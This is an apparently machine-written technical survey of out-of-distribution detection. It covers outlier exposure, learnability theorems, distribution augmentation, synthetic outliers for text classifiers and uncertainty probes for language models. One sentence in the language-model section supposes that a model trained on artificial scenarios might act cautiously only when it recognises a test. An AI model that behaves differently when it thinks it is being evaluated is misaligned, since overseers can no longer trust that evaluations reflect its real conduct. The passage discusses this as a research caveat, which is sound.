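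With the full collection of photographs, this classifier reached a mean AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 85.7% for the best earlier method. It beat that method with as few as 64 photographs. A follow-up paper, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022), compared the classifier with a newer method that scored 91.6%. The classifier needed about 256 photographs to beat this newer method.

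These numbers seem to contradict the volume argument, since 64 points cannot cover even a ten-dimensional cube. So few examples may suffice partly because the task is simple. A single class often forms one compact group, and a few examples of other things can be enough to find features that set it apart. Another possible reason, suggested by Ruff and colleagues, is that each photograph contains patterns at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout, so one image provides many examples of what the known class is not.

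They tested this by blurring the 64 photographs to remove fine detail. Detection got worse quickly, even with slight blurring. This fits their explanation, but they blurred only the outliers, so the classifier could also have learned to separate sharp images from blurred ones regardless of what they showed. The noisy images of Hendrycks and colleagues failed for a similar reason.

Liznerski and colleagues tested the extreme case of using only one outlier image. An evolutionary search for the best image gave a mean AUROC of 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. The search used test performance to choose the image, so the result shows how much one image can contribute, not what a developer could expect in practice. A badly chosen image can be worse than none, since an ordinary classifier's AUROC was 26.3%, well below chance, with the least helpful image the search found. Images with colours similar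 to the known class appeared more often among the worst choices, so outliers similar to that class may be a poor choice when there are very few of them.

The 79.3% came from a hypersphere classifier, which is less sensitive to the choice of outliers. An ordinary classifier divides its feature space with a flat boundary, so the known side extends without limit. The hypersphere classifier turns each image into a vector z and gives the image a probability of exp(−‖z‖²) of belonging to the known class. That probability is 78% at a distance of 0.5 from the origin and 2% at a distance of 2. Training pulls known images towards the origin, and any image far from it, in any direction, counts as an outlier. This classifier did better than the ordinary one with fewer than 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and fewer than about 32 on ImageNet. With more outliers, the choice of method made little difference.

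### Where random photographs do not help

The next table gives mean AUROC for one-class tasks on six datasets, based on results from Liznerski and colleagues. The middle column is for an ordinary classifier trained with a full auxiliary collection (letters for the digits, photographs for the other datasets). The last column is for CLIP with no further training.

| Known class | Best method without outliers | Classifier with auxiliary images | CLIP |
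|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 94.3% | 96.1% | 98.5% |
| One ImageNet class | 91.6% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| One bird species | 59.0% | 84.1% | 97.1% |
| One type of texture | 56.8% | 73.3% | 90.2% |
| One type of clothing | 86.3% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| One digit | 97.6% | 98.4% | 59.0% |

Auxiliary images helped most when they differed from the known class in the same ways as the test outliers. They helped less with textures and hardly at all with clothing. The clearest failure was on photographs of manufactured parts, where the outliers are defects such as a damaged screw. A model can learn to separate screws from cats and trucks without learning to detect damage to a screw's thread. The hypersphere classifier scored about 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, compared with about 99% for the best specialised method, and adding more auxiliary images made almost no difference.

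Both kinds of classifier needed more auxiliary images to do well when Liznerski and colleagues made the known data more varied by treating all classes but one as known. This setup is closer to that of a classifier with many classes, so 64 images is a poor guide to how many such a classifier needs.

Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP to compare each image with two captions, such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and "a photo of something". This method needed no known images or outliers, and it beat the trained classifiers on everything except digits. However, CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, which may well show many of the supposedly unfamiliar objects. The researchers raise this concern, but note that CLIP's developers saw little change on average when they removed overlapping images. Fine-tuning CLIP with outliers still raised AUROC to 94.6% on textures and 96.0% on digits.

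### Stretching a limited collection

If the available outliers are too few or too easy, a developer can alter them. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, call their version of this DivOE. In each training step:

1. Draw a batch of auxiliary images and select a share of them, for example half.
2. Change each selected image in small steps that make the classifier more confident about it, keeping every pixel within a distance ε of its original value.
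3. Train the classifier to be uncertain about both the altered and the unaltered images.

Suppose that "dog" is a known class and the collection includes a photo of a fox. DivOE alters the photo until the classifier is more likely to classify it as a dog, then trains the classifier to be uncertain about the result. ACET uses the same search, but near noise instead of photographs. DivOE also avoids BOOD's risk of accidentally producing an image of another known class, because the picture still shows a fox even after the largest changes Zhu and colleagues tried.

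In the table, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts. The auxiliary images came from Tiny ImageNet for the two CIFAR datasets and from a larger version of ImageNet for ImageNet itself.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, no outliers | 52.2% | 79.7% | 75.2% |
| Best of four other scores, no outliers | 32.8% | 52.9% | 67.6% |
| VOS (generated feature vectors) | 34.3% | 70.9% | 74.0% |
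| Outlier exposure | 13.8% | 27.7% | 61.9% |
| DivOE | 11.7% | 24.8% | 60.1% |

DivOE improved on outlier exposure by two to three percentage points on each dataset. Zhu and colleagues also added it to five other methods that use real outliers, and all five improved on both CIFAR datasets. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where one method's error fell from 30.7% to 20.3%. But altering every auxiliary image could make detection worse, and very large changes removed the advantage over ordinary outlier exposure. Because the altered images stay close to the collected ones, DivOE cannot supply kinds of image that the collection lacks.

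On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure more than halves the error of the best score that needs no outliers, but on ImageNet it reduces that error by less than six percentage points and still accepts over 60% of unfamiliar images. ImageNet has a thousand varied known classes, so the auxiliary images have much more to surround. Methods that pick the most informative auxiliary images did not solve this. Two of them had higher errors on ImageNet than outlier exposure did, at 66.3% and 67.8%.

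### Learning from what arrives after deployment

A model in use receives unlabelled inputs at no extra cost, and the unfamiliar ones among them are exactly the kind it needs to detect. The difficulty, which the ensemble method ERD also addresses, is that most of the inputs are familiar. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe the mixture as

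P_wild = (1 − π)·P_in + π·P_out,

where π is the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure would train the model to be uncertain about the whole mixture, including the familiar part. The method of Du and colleagues, called SAL (Separate And Learn), first tries to pick out the unfamiliar inputs:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. For each unlabelled input, treat the classifier's own prediction as the correct label and compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how training on that input would change the weights. Subtract the average gradient of the labelled data.
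3. Find the single direction v along which these gradients vary most. Each input's score is the square of its gradient's component along v.
4. Set a threshold that 95% of the labelled examples fall below, and treat the unlabelled inputs above it as candidate outliers.
5. Train a detector to separate the labelled data from the candidates, while continuing to train the classifier.

The method works because familiar inputs, which the classifier already fits well, produce small gradients, while many unfamiliar inputs produce larger gradients that point in a similar direction.

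With CIFAR-100 as the known data and textures making up 10% of the unlabelled mixture, the filter missed 30% of the textures and wrongly selected 3.7% of the familiar images. Out of 1,000 unlabelled images, it would select 70 textures and about 33 familiar images, so about a third of its selections would be wrong. The detector trained on them still accepted only 5.7% of new textures as familiar. Using the filter's score without training a detector gave an error of 36.4%.

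The filter misses the unfamiliar inputs that matter most, those to which the classifier assigns a class with a probability close to 100%. The loss and its gradient are both close to zero for these inputs, so the filter can't separate them from familiar ones. The detector can still learn to reject such an input, but only if it resembles other outliers that the filter found.

Du and colleagues report a mean FPR95 of 1.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 18.9% for outlier exposure on the same mixture. But the outliers in the mixture came from the same dataset as the test outliers. Du and colleagues also ran a stricter test with CIFAR-10, using random web photographs as the outliers in the mixture. The table compares the two setups, with results averaged over the same five test sets. WOODS is an earlier method for mixed data.

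| Method, CIFAR-10 as known data | Test outliers from the same dataset as those in the mixture | Test outliers from other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 7.4% | 17.9% |
| Energy margin | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| WOODS | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| SAL | 0.7% | 7.5% |

SAL remained the best on average, but its error was ten times higher and its lead over WOODS was smaller. Even a smaller change of source can matter. Du and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the known data, put cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures in the mixture and tested on resized ones. SAL accepted 43.1% of the resized pictures. When they swapped the two versions, it accepted 19.3%. Both versions come from the same dataset, so part of SAL's near-perfect performance elsewhere may depend on traces of image processing, as Doorenbos and colleagues found for generated outliers.

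Near outliers were harder to detect even when those in the unlabelled mixture and those in the test came from the same source. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 images in both the mixture and the test, SAL accepted 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 test images and WOODS accepted 38.9%.

Du and colleagues prove limits on the errors of both the filter and the final detector. The proof requires more data as the number of weights grows, and it assumes that future outliers follow the same distribution P_out as those in the mixture. Like ERD, SAL therefore suits a novelty that keeps recurring better than one that appears for the first time.

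### Adding outliers to real scenes

A collection of separate photographs is less useful for object detectors, which must find several things in one picture. A detector for street scenes learns to treat everything outside its known classes as background, so it may not detect a sofa on the road. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) therefore combine real and generated data in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They use Stable Diffusion to insert unusual objects, taken from a list of 90 that ChatGPT generated, into real street photographs. A second model draws a box around each object and identifies failed edits. The detector then trains on the edited scenes with one extra class for all unfamiliar objects.

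They measure average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects, draws accurate boxes and avoids false alarms. On real photographs of obstacles on roads, their detector scored 47.6%, while VOS scored 1.4%. VOS changes how a detector assesses the boxes it has already drawn, so it cannot recover an object the detector missed.

As in the earlier work on photographs, a fraction of the outliers provided most of the benefit. Average precision on road obstacles was 12.0% with no edited scenes, 46.4% with a quarter of them and 48.7% with all of them. On the known classes, average precision fell from 40.4% to 40.0% with a quarter of the edited scenes and to 38.7% with all of them.

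Ilyas and colleagues also checked whether the detectors had only memorised the listed objects, 20 of which appear in the test photographs. On a test with small objects on roads, removing those 20 from training lowered one detector's average precision from 32.0% to 30.5%, while removing 20 other objects lowered it to 31.5%. A second detector's score fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the 20 test objects and to 25.1% without the 20 others. The detectors could therefore find objects that were not on their list, and for the second detector the variety of the list mattered at least as much as its overlap with the test.

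## What learning theory proves about detecting the unseen

Experiments only show how a detector handles the unfamiliar inputs that researchers chose to test. A theorem can also cover inputs that nobody has seen, but it needs some assumption about where they lie. The main theoretical results differ in that assumption and in how much data they require.

### The answer depends on the reference

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) proved in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that a classifier trained to separate real data from artificial samples finds the regions where the real data are dense relative to the distribution that produced the artificial samples, called the reference distribution. Training such a classifier was already a common heuristic.

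Let h(x) be the data's density at x divided by the reference's density. To accept x as normal when h(x) exceeds a chosen threshold ρ, the developer labels the data "normal" with a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ), labels the reference samples "anomalous" with a total weight of ρ/(1 + ρ), and trains a classifier on both. As with a reject class, the classifier learns p(in|x), with ρ in place of λ. This probability is h(x) / [h(x) + ρ], which exceeds 50% exactly when h(x) > ρ. Steinwart and colleagues prove that the classifier's error approaches the lowest possible value if and only if the region it accepts approaches the region where h(x) > ρ. They also prove that a suitably tuned support vector machine approaches this minimum error as the numbers of real and reference samples grow together.

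A thermometer example shows how much the reference matters. Suppose room temperatures lie between 10 and 30 °C, ρ = 1, and every density is constant within each of three ranges. Then h in each range is the fraction of the data in that range divided by the fraction of the reference distribution in it.

| | 10–18 °C | 18–22 °C | 22–30 °C | Accepted as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5% | 80% | 15% | |
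| Uniform reference | 40% (h = 0.13) | 20% (h = 4) | 40% (h = 0.38) | 18–22 °C |
| Reference of mostly cold rooms | 80% (h = 0.06) | 15% (h = 5.3) | 5% (h = 3) | 18–30 °C |
| Reference that nearly copies the data | 2.5% (h = 2) | 90% (h = 0.89) | 7.5% (h = 2) | 10–18 °C and 22–30 °C |

The cold reference suits a developer who worries about heating failures, but with it the classifier accepts a reading of 28 °C. The near copy contains even more ordinary temperatures than the data do, so the classifier rejects the most common readings.

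Each answer is correct for its reference, because the reference and the threshold together define what counts as an anomaly. Errors arise when the developer wants to detect something specific, such as network intrusions, and guesses the wrong reference for it, which Steinwart and colleagues call model error. A classifier can then solve the density problem almost perfectly and still detect intrusions poorly, and more samples will not help. Steinwart and colleagues also warn that their proof covers only samples drawn from the chosen reference and weighted accordingly, and that other ways of making artificial samples may work badly.

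The framework does let developers compare detectors without real anomalies. They need only the share of held-out data that a detector rejects and the share of reference samples that it accepts. Steinwart and colleagues did this using a uniform reference and 12 measurements of one computer's network traffic, recorded over 16 months. At nearly every threshold, their support vector machine had a much lower error than a standard one that learned from the data alone. They acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the standard method, which doesn't use a reference. The test also used uniform samples in place of real intrusions.

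Four years earlier, Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, had fitted a flexible boundary around the real data alone and used uniformly distributed artificial outliers only to choose the boundary's two settings. The share of outliers inside the boundary estimates the volume it encloses, so they looked for settings that enclosed little volume and rejected few real examples. For 400 pictures of the digit 3, reduced to about 30 dimensions, a reliable estimate required 100,000 outliers. They advised that a classifier trained on such outliers should draw a closed boundary, because otherwise it may accept remote inputs as normal.

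### When no detector can succeed

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study what an algorithm can learn from labelled in-distribution data alone. They call OOD detection learnable if the algorithm's error approaches that of the best detector in its model class as the training data grow. The same guaranteed rate must hold for every pair of known and novel distributions under consideration. Ordinary classification can meet a similar standard for all distributions at once, but OOD detection cannot.

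The reason is a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy. If α is the share of test inputs that are novel, then for every α

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) · lowest error on known inputs + α · lowest error on novel inputs.

Different detectors can achieve the two errors on the right. A detector that accepts every input never rejects a known one, while a detector that rejects every input never accepts a novel one. The condition therefore requires a single detector that does as well on both errors.

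The condition fails when known and novel inputs overlap. Suppose a detector must tell digits from letters, and 10% of digits are zeros and 10% of letters are o's with exactly the same shape. Accepting that shape lets in 10% of letters, while rejecting it loses 10% of digits. If half of the inputs are letters, the lowest possible error is 5%, but the condition requires 0%. The better choice also depends on α, the share of inputs that are letters, because accepting the shape causes fewer errors only when α is less than half. The training digits look the same whatever α is, so no algorithm can learn from them which choice to make.

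Fang and colleagues use this condition to prove that OOD detection is not learnable over all possible distributions, unless every detector in the model class accepts the same inputs. Ruling out overlap is not enough to rescue it. Detection remains unlearnable if three things hold:

- For every input, the model class contains a detector that rejects it.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which means there is a largest set of inputs for which it can produce every pattern of acceptance and rejection.
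- There is no limit to how many different inputs a detector in the class can accept.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet the first two conditions, and they meet the third when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for AUROC.

### Cases that escape the impossibility theorems

The third condition fails if the number of possible inputs is finite. A learner can then accept the inputs it has seen and reject all others, and eventually it will have seen all but the rarest known inputs. This requires a model class flexible enough to produce almost every pattern of acceptance and rejection, which is conceivable for the about 32,000 DNA sequences in the MOD experiments.

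Digital images are also finite in number, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32×32 pixels. The impossibility theorem for AUROC applies once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) · log(14d + 7), where d is a VC dimension that measures the model's flexibility. Even if d is a trillion, that threshold is below 10^15, so in practice the theorem still applies to photographs.

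A second restriction that can make detection learnable is to consider only a finite list of in-distribution datasets, as developers do in practice. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each dataset on the list, a single detector is nearly optimal both on the known inputs and on every novel distribution that might accompany them. The algorithm may be designed for the list, so it only has to identify which dataset it has. The main difficulty is then whether a suitable detector exists.

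Detection is also learnable if known and novel inputs together cover the space fairly evenly and some detector of limited complexity separates them perfectly. Any region without known inputs must then contain novel ones, so the learner can treat a lack of training data in a region as evidence that inputs there are novel. Fairly even coverage is a plausible assumption when each input is a few sensor readings, but it fails for photographs in pixel space, where almost all possible images look like random noise.

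The most useful positive result is for far OOD inputs. If a minimum distance separates novel inputs from known ones and the input space is bounded, a nearest-neighbour detector becomes reliable as the amount of data grows. Fang and colleagues leave the theory of near OOD detection open, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Letting the required sample size vary

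Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, drop the requirement that one rate hold for every distribution. In their non-uniform version, the algorithm draws known examples until it meets its own stopping condition. It must eventually stop and, with high probability, have low error when it does, but the number of examples it needs does not have to be known in advance.

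Suppose known inputs form k equally common clusters, each narrower than a distance τ, and every novel input lies more than τ from every known one. A detector that accepts everything within τ of a training example never accepts a novel input. The only known inputs it rejects are those from clusters with no training example. Reducing the average share of known inputs it rejects to 5% takes about 29 examples if k = 10 and about 3,000 if k = 1,000. Some finite sample size is enough for any particular k, but no single size is enough for every k.

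The table summarises the main results. A convex region is one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

| Assumption about known and novel inputs | Learnable if the sample size can vary? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than τ apart, with τ known | Yes | Only if the known inputs' spread has a known limit |
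| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes gradually | Yes | Only if the known inputs' spread has a known limit |
| They do not overlap, and the known inputs occupy a convex region in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| As in the row above, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with a limit on their spread |

The impossibility result in the first row, from Garov and Chaudhuri, holds for any detector, so it is stronger than the one from Fang and colleagues, which relies on the limited flexibility of the model class. Suppose known inputs appear to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They might instead avoid one tiny gap, with every novel input at a single point inside it. If the gap is narrow enough, the training examples will almost certainly look the same either way. A learner that accepts the spaces between its examples may therefore accept every novel input,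 while one that rejects those spaces will reject almost all known inputs.

For any learner, some case of this kind gives an expected error of at least α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are novel. When 10% of inputs are novel, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting everything. A related example, which uses a model class with a VC dimension of 1, disproves an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

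Some near OOD detection is possible when density changes gradually (third row). Suppose inputs are single numbers and the density of novel inputs can rise by at most 2 per unit of distance. This density is zero at every known example, so the interval within 0.01 of an example contains at most 0.02% of novel inputs. A learner can safely accept many such intervals if it is given the limit on the rate of change.

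For convex regions, the learner accepts the smallest convex shape around its examples. This fails if nearly all known inputs lie exactly on a circle, because a polygon with its corners on a circle touches the circle nowhere else. Requiring the known inputs to have a probability density rules out that case. But the data could still lie in a thin ring, and the thinner the ring, the more examples the learner needs.

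### Deciding when to stop

In the clusters example, a user can decide when to stop by testing the detector on fresh known inputs. If the detector accepts 59 in a row, the user can be 95% confident that it rejects fewer than 5% of known inputs. Repeated tests must be stricter, because each test gives the detector another chance to pass by luck.

The user therefore can't know in advance how much data the test will need, and a developer with a fixed dataset may run out before the test succeeds. The test also doesn't measure how the detector handles novel inputs, and the guarantee that it rejects them all depends on τ. If the user sets τ to 1 and some novel inputs lie only 0.5 from the data, the detector may accept them and still pass the test.

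If the spread of the data is known, a fixed number of examples is again enough, but that number is often too large to be practical. For known inputs in n dimensions that are at most R apart, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space into fewer than M = (2√n · R/τ)^n small cells. They show that (M/ε) · log(M/ε) examples are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − ε. With R = 10, τ = 1 and ε = 5%, that is about 155,000 examples in two dimensions and about 10^21 in ten. These figures are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, and data with a low intrinsic dimension occupy far fewer cells.

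Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between known and novel inputs. Another possible reason is that benchmarks test average cases, while the theorems let an adversary choose the worst one.

### Protection within a set distance of the auxiliary data

Auxiliary inputs give a learner some information about where novelties might lie. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove how the value of that information depends on the difference between the auxiliary inputs and the real novelties. They measure the difference by the transport distance W, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the auxiliary inputs to turn their distribution into that of the novelties. For ordinary outlier exposure, they prove that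 with high probability

loss in use ≤ lowest achievable loss with the auxiliary distribution + λ·L·W + sampling error.

The model's loss in deployment is its classification loss on known inputs plus λ times the uncertainty penalty on real unfamiliar inputs. L is the maximum rate at which that penalty can change with distance. More data reduces the sampling error but does not change λ·L·W.

Their method, distributional-augmented OOD learning (DAL), prepares the model for every distribution within a transport distance r of the auxiliary one. In each training step:

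1. Compute the features of a batch of auxiliary images.
2. Shift each feature vector in 10 small steps that make the model less uncertain about it, with a penalty on large shifts.
3. Adjust that penalty to keep the average shift close to r.
4. Train the model to be uncertain about the shifted features.

In the resulting bound, λ·L·W becomes λ·L·max(W − r, 0). The table shows both terms for λ = 1, L = 0.2 and r = 3.

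| Distance W from auxiliary inputs to real novelties | Outlier exposure | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

This protection raises the first term of the bound, which becomes the lowest achievable loss against the worst distribution within r. That loss rises with r. If r is large enough, the worst distribution can include auxiliary inputs that coincide with known ones, so the model has to be uncertain about inputs it should classify.

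With a large collection of web photographs as auxiliary inputs, DAL reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 4.7% to 2.7% when CIFAR-10 was the known data, and from 43.1% to 29.7% when CIFAR-100 was. When CIFAR-10 was the known data and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which is more similar to it, the share fell from 29.4% to 25.5%. The theorem supports these results only indirectly, because it assumes an exact search for the worst distribution, while the algorithm searches approximately in a feature space that changes during training.

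Even within the distance r, the guarantee applies to the average loss, so the model can still be confident about some unfamiliar inputs. W is also an average, so r = 3 covers a case in which 3% of the auxiliary inputs move by 100 units and the rest don't move, but not one in which they all move by 100.

Beyond that distance, the guarantee weakens steadily. Each further unit adds λ·L to the bound, as in ordinary outlier exposure. Once the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, it no longer guarantees anything. The model may still detect novel inputs this far away, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

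A developer also can't check in advance which side of the limit novel inputs will fall on, because measuring W requires a sample of those inputs. The minimax theorem for uniform sampling doesn't require such a sample, but it is too weak to help with images. ATOL's conditions cover only the outliers its generator produces.

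## Generated unfamiliar examples for text and language models

Theorems about distance suit images better than text, because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but no token lies halfway between "safe" and "unsafe", and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Methods such as ACET and DivOE, which alter an input in small steps, therefore can't work directly on text.

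The number of possible texts also grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 sequences of 20 tokens, roughly the length of one sentence, and almost all of them are gibberish. A model can easily learn to reject gibberish without becoming more cautious about a fluent question on an unfamiliar subject, so useful auxiliary text has to be fluent. Developers can collect fluent text, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in their text experiments with outlier exposure, or have a language model write it.

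### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

A classifier of news comments has a definite training set, so "outside the training data" has a fairly clear meaning. A general language model is trained on much of the web, where nearly every subject appears somewhere, and its developer may not publish the data. Some inputs are clearly familiar to such a model and others are clearly strange, but there is no accepted way to classify those in between. Defining unfamiliar inputs by their perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, is circular because it calls an input unfamiliar when the model is unfamiliar with it.

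It is also unclear how generated examples should vary. The individual coordinates of a model's internal vectors have no fixed meaning, and the distinctions a model draws depend on its training. Generated scenarios can look artificial, so a model might learn to be cautious only when it recognises a test, much as image detectors learned to recognise traces of resizing.

Researchers avoid the general problem by choosing a narrower definition of "unfamiliar", such as text outside one classifier's task, questions that the model gets wrong, or questions that have no answer. These definitions can differ greatly. A very hard maths problem has an answer even if the model can't find it, unlike a problem that can't be solved because a number is missing.

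### Writing outliers for a text classifier

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, work with classifiers that have a narrow task. One labels comments from news sites as toxic or non-toxic. Another judges whether a language model's response is harmful, and its training data covers non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Abbas and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B write the outliers:

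- **Far outliers**, such as maths problems, took two prompts. The first described the problems and requested ten. The second gave five problems as examples and requested more, which made the results more varied.
- **Near outliers**, such as film reviews, took one prompt, which included real examples of the known data as a reference.

After removing invalid and repetitive texts, they trained a smaller model, Llama-2 13B, with a reject class for the outliers. The table shows the share of unfamiliar texts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the known ones. The third column gives the best result from four scores, including confidence and energy, for a classifier trained without outliers. The last column is for a model trained on real outliers from the same dataset as the test. A developer would rarely have such outliers.

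| Known data | Unfamiliar text | No outliers | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| News comments | Programming problems | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| News comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| News comments | Statements about minorities | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Unethical behaviour | Maths problems | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
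| Unethical behaviour | Programming problems | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

The prompts probably explain much of this success, because they describe the same category that appears in the test. Abbas and colleagues requested implicitly toxic texts about minority groups, which is what one test dataset contains. For maths problems, they required each solution to end with the same marker that the test dataset uses, so a detector given the solutions could identify them by the marker alone. A language model can evidently replace a dataset that the developer can describe but doesn't have, but preparing for a kind of input nobody has thought of is much harder.

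One experiment tested a detector on programming problems, which were missing from the generated outliers. The detector was trained on generated statements about minorities and generated maths problems, and it rejected every programming problem. Results were much worse without the maths problems. On one test set, the error was 41 percentage points higher than that of a detector trained on real statements about minorities.

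Some of the remaining errors are debatable. The detector labelled 145 of the statements about minorities as toxic or non-toxic instead of rejecting them, and 111 of those labels were correct. Counting these labels as errors assumes that a model should refuse to judge a toxic statement just because it comes from a different dataset.

The reject class sometimes reduced accuracy on the known data. In the test with sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.9%, though training on real outliers also lowered it, to 73.5%. A separate detector avoids this loss because it leaves the classifier unchanged. With news comments as the known data, such a detector accepted 8.1% of film reviews and 14.5% of statements about minorities, close to the results with a reject class.

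Abbas and colleagues also added a detector to a reward model, which scores a language model's responses during training. The reward model ranked pairs of chat responses correctly 98% of the time, but only 58% of the time for maths and code. After training on generated outliers, the detector distinguished chat from maths and code with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% after training on real outliers. A developer could use the detector to discard scores that are likely to be wrong.

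### Weakening the model instead of changing the questions

The difficulty with a capable general model is finding questions that it gets wrong. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) argues that hard questions absent from the training data are becoming scarce and expensive. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $120,000 to build. Leading models' accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a larger expert-level test, rose from under 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

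Hager and colleagues therefore keep easy questions and weaken the model. Their aim is to train a probe, a single linear layer that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether its answer is correct. If the model answers every training question correctly, the probe learns to predict success every time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a weakened copy of the model, either by applying dropout to its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, or by "unlearning", which trains the copy to do worse on a set of easy science questions.
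2. Give the copy 1,000 easy questions, and record its internal states and whether each answer is correct.
3. Train the probe on those records.
4. Use the probe on the original model, whose answers stay the same.

The copy has to make some mistakes but stay similar enough to the original for the probe to transfer. The similarity between the two models' internal states was 0.91 at a dropout rate of 4% and 0.49 at 24%, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Hager and colleagues choose the setting at which the probe's predictions on easy questions vary most, so they don't need hard questions to choose it.

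The table gives Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that an answer is correct and the outcome, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. These probes read the model's state after it has answered. MMLU-Pro is a difficult multiple-choice test, and ARC-Easy has school science questions.

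| Test | Model | Accuracy | Ordinary probe | Unlearning | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Llama 8B | 24.7% | 0.494 | 0.320 | 0.227 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 | 55.1% | 0.396 | 0.323 | 0.292 |
| GPQA | Gemma 12B | 32.3% | 0.598 | 0.330 | 0.531 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 8B | 36.6% | 0.423 | 0.281 | 0.219 |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 | 68.0% | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 12B | 52.6% | 0.387 | 0.269 | 0.301 |
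| ARC-Easy | Llama 8B | 92.9% | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| ARC-Easy | Phi-4 | 97.9% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.054 |
| ARC-Easy | Gemma 12B | 97.1% | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.026 |

Hager and colleagues also trained probes that read the model's state before it answers, giving 12 comparisons on the two hard tests. Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of them and unlearning in 10. The improvements were large, but the ordinary probes were very poor. In 8 of the 12 comparisons, the dropout probe still did worse than always predicting 50%.

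The probes mainly became less confident overall. Their ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones, measured by AUROC, improved in only 6 of the 12 comparisons with dropout and 4 with unlearning. On the easy test, dropout made the Brier score worse in 5 of 6 comparisons.

Unanswerable questions, such as which way an unseen coin landed, would be easier to produce as training examples of uncertainty. Hager and colleagues tested a similar idea by training probes to recognise ambiguous questions. The Brier score improved in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but AUROC often fell. Ambiguity is aleatoric uncertainty, and recognising it is evidently a poor way to tell which questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

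### Training on questions with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained language models to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable maths problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems, for example by deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the numbers could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, so the problem has no single answer. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged 87% of them sound.

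Reinforcement learning then adjusted the models to increase the reward they received. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or "I don't know" to an unsolvable one, and 0 for any other response. The table compares models trained only on solvable problems with models trained on a mix in which 10% of the problems were unsolvable.

| Model | Refuses generated unanswerable maths | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on school maths | Accuracy on competition maths (AMC 2023) |
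|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

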